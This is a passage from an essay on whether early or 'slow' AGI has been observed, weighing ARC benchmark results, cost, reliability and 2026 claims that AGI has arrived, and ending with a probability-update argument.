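But the expensive stage was short, which weakens the slow-version argument whatever one thinks about trials. If slow AGI turns into ordinary AGI within a few years, someone who looks at a random time before ordinary AGI will probably be looking before slow AGI too. Suppose AGI takes a century of research and the slow stage is the last two years. In each of the first 98 years, an observer would see no slow AGI and would be wrong to conclude that AGI is impossible.

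The o3 result also partly supports McCarthy's side. François Chollet, who devised the ARC tests, wrote that nobody could have reached these scores by giving GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model, more compute. Simple programs that searched through possible rules had scored up to 50 percent years earlier, when language models scored close to zero. Chollet thought o3 succeeded because it could search for a new solution to each puzzle, and that further progress would take new ideas. This is a good argument against the view that GPT-4 was already a slow version of o3, but it doesn't show how many trials OpenAI needed to find the new method.

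### Slow, expensive or unreliable

The o3 preview was expensive but not particularly slow. It took 13.8 minutes per puzzle with 1,024 attempts and 1.3 minutes with six, so most of the attempts must have run at the same time. If they had run one after another at 1.3 minutes each, a puzzle would have taken about 22 hours. Developers can often choose between a slow system that uses fewer chips and an expensive one that uses more chips at once. A search for a slow AGI should therefore also include fast systems that are extremely expensive.

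Unreliability is a different fault. If a system gets a problem right 60 percent of the time, and somebody can check the answers cheaply, five independent tries will produce at least one right answer 99 percent of the time. In that case, paying for more tries makes the system more reliable. But if the system makes the same mistake every time, more tries don't help. o3 failed about 34 of the 400 public puzzles even with 1,024 attempts at each, and ARC Prize described those puzzles as straightforward for people. Waiting longer would probably have helped with some of them, but there is no reason to think it would have helped with all.

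Small error rates also compound over long jobs. A system that does each step correctly 99 percent of the time will finish a 100-step job without a mistake only 37 percent of the time, unless it notices and corrects its errors. An employer would not keep a human assistant who completed only one job in three, however quickly and cheaply they worked. So a system can be fast, cheap and very capable on single questions and still fall short of AGI.

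By 2026 the first ARC test no longer separated people from machines. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the model, tested in July, scored 97.5 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4 percent on its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games that come without instructions, so the player has to explore to find the goal. People can solve all of them, but the model scored only 30.16 percent.

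On 3 September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on the same games under ARC Prize's standard conditions, in which the model carries forward only the notes it selects. It scored 99.9 percent with software that also preserved its hidden reasoning between requests. The better result cost about $19,000, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Human testers received about $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses, so the same money would have paid for roughly 1,470 attempts. ARC Prize thinks the energy the brain uses is a closer comparison, and by that measure a person's attempt costs less than a tenth of a cent.

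A single slowdown factor can't describe a system like Astra. Its two scores differ by 37 points, though both come from the same model. Most of its failures under the standard conditions apparently came from losing track of what it had worked out, and the other software made it both faster and more accurate. Under the standard conditions, Astra also cost less when it thought more. It scored 62.7 percent for $26,000 at its highest effort setting and 17.5 percent for $38,000 at a low setting, perhaps because it wasted more moves when it thought less.

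### Whether anybody has now seen early AGI

Several prominent people think premise 5 is already out of date. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) quotes Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, who said after Astra's release that "AGI has arrived". It also quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Both have a financial interest in the claim, and neither defined AGI or named a test for it that Astra had passed.

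Test results also support the case. Astra finished 96 percent of the ARC-AGI-3 levels in fewer moves than the median person who completed them, although the games were new to it. ARC Prize had expected people to keep an advantage in the number of moves, because a machine might need far more exploring to solve a game. Astra also invented a compact notation for the rules and positions of each game. In a separate test, where it could run its own code, it wrote a set of tools for every game, such as programs to find routes through a maze and predict where the guards would go. This looks much more like general problem-solving than the narrow skill of a chess program.

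ARC Prize still declined to call Astra AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It also pointed out that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. Its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", as quoted in The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Chollet had proposed a different standard in 2024, that AGI will have arrived when nobody can make up tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. That standard is demanding but hard to apply, since nobody can know that no such task remains.

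Other scores were uneven. The AGI Society lists results that OpenAI reported for Astra, including 97.6 percent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Astra scored 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of ordinary computer programs, and 41.4 percent on AutomationBench. Company figures need some caution. The Next Web reports that a Fortune journalist compared saved copies of OpenAI's launch page and found that five numbers had changed after publication. The listed rate of made-up answers for Astra changed from 4.2 percent to 2 percent within the day, and later back to 4.2 percent.

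The argument intensified on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous nineteenth-century problem about prime numbers. Elon Musk responded that superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, had arrived. According to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026), he named no particular model and presented no specific evidence. Even if the proof is correct, a person and a machine produced it together, and superhuman ability in mathematics would not by itself mean superhuman ability in all intellectual work.

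LeCun was unconvinced for another reason. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) reports his reply that no car can yet drive itself in all conditions, something most 17-year-olds learn to do in 20 hours of practice, and that no robot comes close to what an 8-year-old can do. Someone answered that the 17-year-old already had 17 years of training. That is a fair objection to the 20-hour figure, but it doesn't address the gap between robots and 8-year-olds.

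AGI in the sense used here covers intellectual work and not the control of a body, so LeCun's examples matter less than the uneven results on office and computer tasks. On that definition, the public evidence up to November 2026 doesn't establish that any one system is AGI, although the claim that early versions exist is no longer absurd. Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, notes that the meaning of the term has slipped since the time when only technical papers used it. The AGI Society found no generally accepted test, so the two sides can agree on every score and still disagree about premise 5.

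Outsiders may also be unable to see the best systems. In September, OpenAI credited a proposed proof about the equations of fluid flow to an internal model more capable than Astra. The AGI Society sensibly warned against crediting Astra with another model's work. But if a company can keep its best model private for months, "nobody has seen one" may mean only that nobody outside the company has.

People can revise their probabilities before the dispute is settled. Suppose somebody started with a 50 percent probability that AGI is possible and lowered it to 49 percent because there was no slow AGI by 2020. They now judge that systems as capable as those of 2026 had a 60 percent chance of appearing by this time if AGI is possible, and a 20 percent chance if it isn't. Their probability that AGI is possible rises to 74 percent. If they had instead lowered it to 23 percent, it would rise to 47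 percent, close to the original 50.

The 60 and 20 are illustrative, and a critic can dispute them. Someone who thinks that AGI needs an ingredient no computer can have, and that the tests of 2026 don't measure it, might expect such systems equally in both cases and so not change their mind. They would then need to say which intellectual task requires the ingredient, so that people could check whether a computer ever does it.
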